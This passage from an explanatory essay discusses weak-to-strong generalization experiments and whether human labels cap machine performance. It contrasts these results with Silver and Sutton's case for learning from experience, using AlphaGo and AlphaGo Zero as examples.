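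The evidence on whether students copy their supervisors' mistakes is mixed. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones did, despite having more capacity to copy them. But when each question included the supervisor's answer, which made imitation trivial, the average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. Rewarding the student's confidence then raised it only to about 0.05. In a test with artificial supervisors of equal accuracy, students improved a lot on those whose errors were random and hardly at all on those whose errors they could compute exactly.

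The other reason is that the text used to train GPT-4 very likely included questions like the ones in the tests, along with good answers written by people, so the weak labels may only have had to bring out an ability the model already had. A superhuman ability would not appear in any human text, and might be harder to bring out.

The team ran the ImageNet experiment to answer this objection. DINO was trained without category labels, so the student's knowledge of whippets came from pictures alone, and AlexNet's faulty labels were still enough to bring it out. This shows that the effect doesn't require the answers to have been in the pretraining data. The experiment is weaker evidence about superhuman abilities, because people are good at naming objects and DINO learned from photographs that people took to show recognisable things.

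People's labels may also be reliable only on easy cases. The team studied this situation with chess puzzles, which have difficulty ratings. Strong models trained on correct solutions to easy puzzles improved overall, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than before, and sometimes slightly worse.

The few tests that train models on human labels and grade them against a better answer key show smaller gains over the labellers than would be possible if human errors were random. Noisy Student beat ImageNet's labels by half a percentage point. Krause's retinal network, which learned mostly from ordinary doctors' grades, agreed with the specialists' consensus about as well as a single specialist did. This suggests that a good share of human errors is systematic, though there are too few comparisons to estimate how large a share.

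### Learning from experience

David Silver and Richard Sutton, leading researchers in reinforcement learning, doubt that human labels can take machines much further. In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a reward that depends on the result, and adjusts itself to earn more. In their essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton argue that training on human data has produced remarkably general systems, but that superhuman abilities will come from agents "learning predominantly from experience". Training a system to reproduce what people know does little to make it discover anything new. The essay comes from a forthcoming MIT Press book, *Designing an Intelligence*, according to Crouse's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?* (2025).

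The argument continues one that Sutton made in 2019. According to the summary in The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, Sutton argued that the biggest advances in AI have come from machines that improve themselves with a lot of computing power and little built-in human knowledge. AlexNet's victory over hand-designed features fits this pattern, but AlexNet still depended on more than a million human labels.

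The best evidence for Silver and Sutton's view comes from the board game Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which Silver led, first learned to predict expert players' moves and then improved by playing against itself. In 2016 it beat the champion Lee Sedol, playing one move that commentators thought no person would have played. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. Given only the rules, it learned by playing against itself and won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee. For comparison, DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network, which had learned the experts' habits, including bad ones, predicted their moves better but lost to the self-taught one.

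Human data does not always limit how well a model can perform. Guan's digit experiments show that a student can be right more than 90% of the time when its teacher is right 20% of the time, and the models trained on AlexNet's labels show that some improvement survives even when the errors are not random. The claim that human data sets a limit is much harder to rebut when the errors are systematic. If every expert overvalues the same move, training on more expert games will reinforce the mistake, whereas a program that plays out the game will lose and can learn why.

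The weak-to-strong results also support part of the argument. The DINO network's advantage over AlexNet could not have come from AlexNet's labels. It came from the photographs the network had learned from earlier, and the labels mainly taught it which names to use. However, Silver and Sutton have in mind learning by acting in the world, which DINO did not do.

AlphaGo Zero had two advantages that most uses of computer vision lack. It could easily play millions of games, and the rules of Go determined who had won. The same is true of AlphaProof, Silver's later project at DeepMind, which searches for mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Nothing in a photograph rewards a program for answering "Samoyed", and if people define the category, as they do with "restaurant", no result could prove them all wrong. The nearest equivalent is an outcome label, such as a biopsy result, which takes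 far longer to obtain than the result of a game. The rules of Go also settle which outcome to reward, whereas a hospital has to choose one, and a program that learns from experience will pursue that outcome efficiently even if it is the wrong one.
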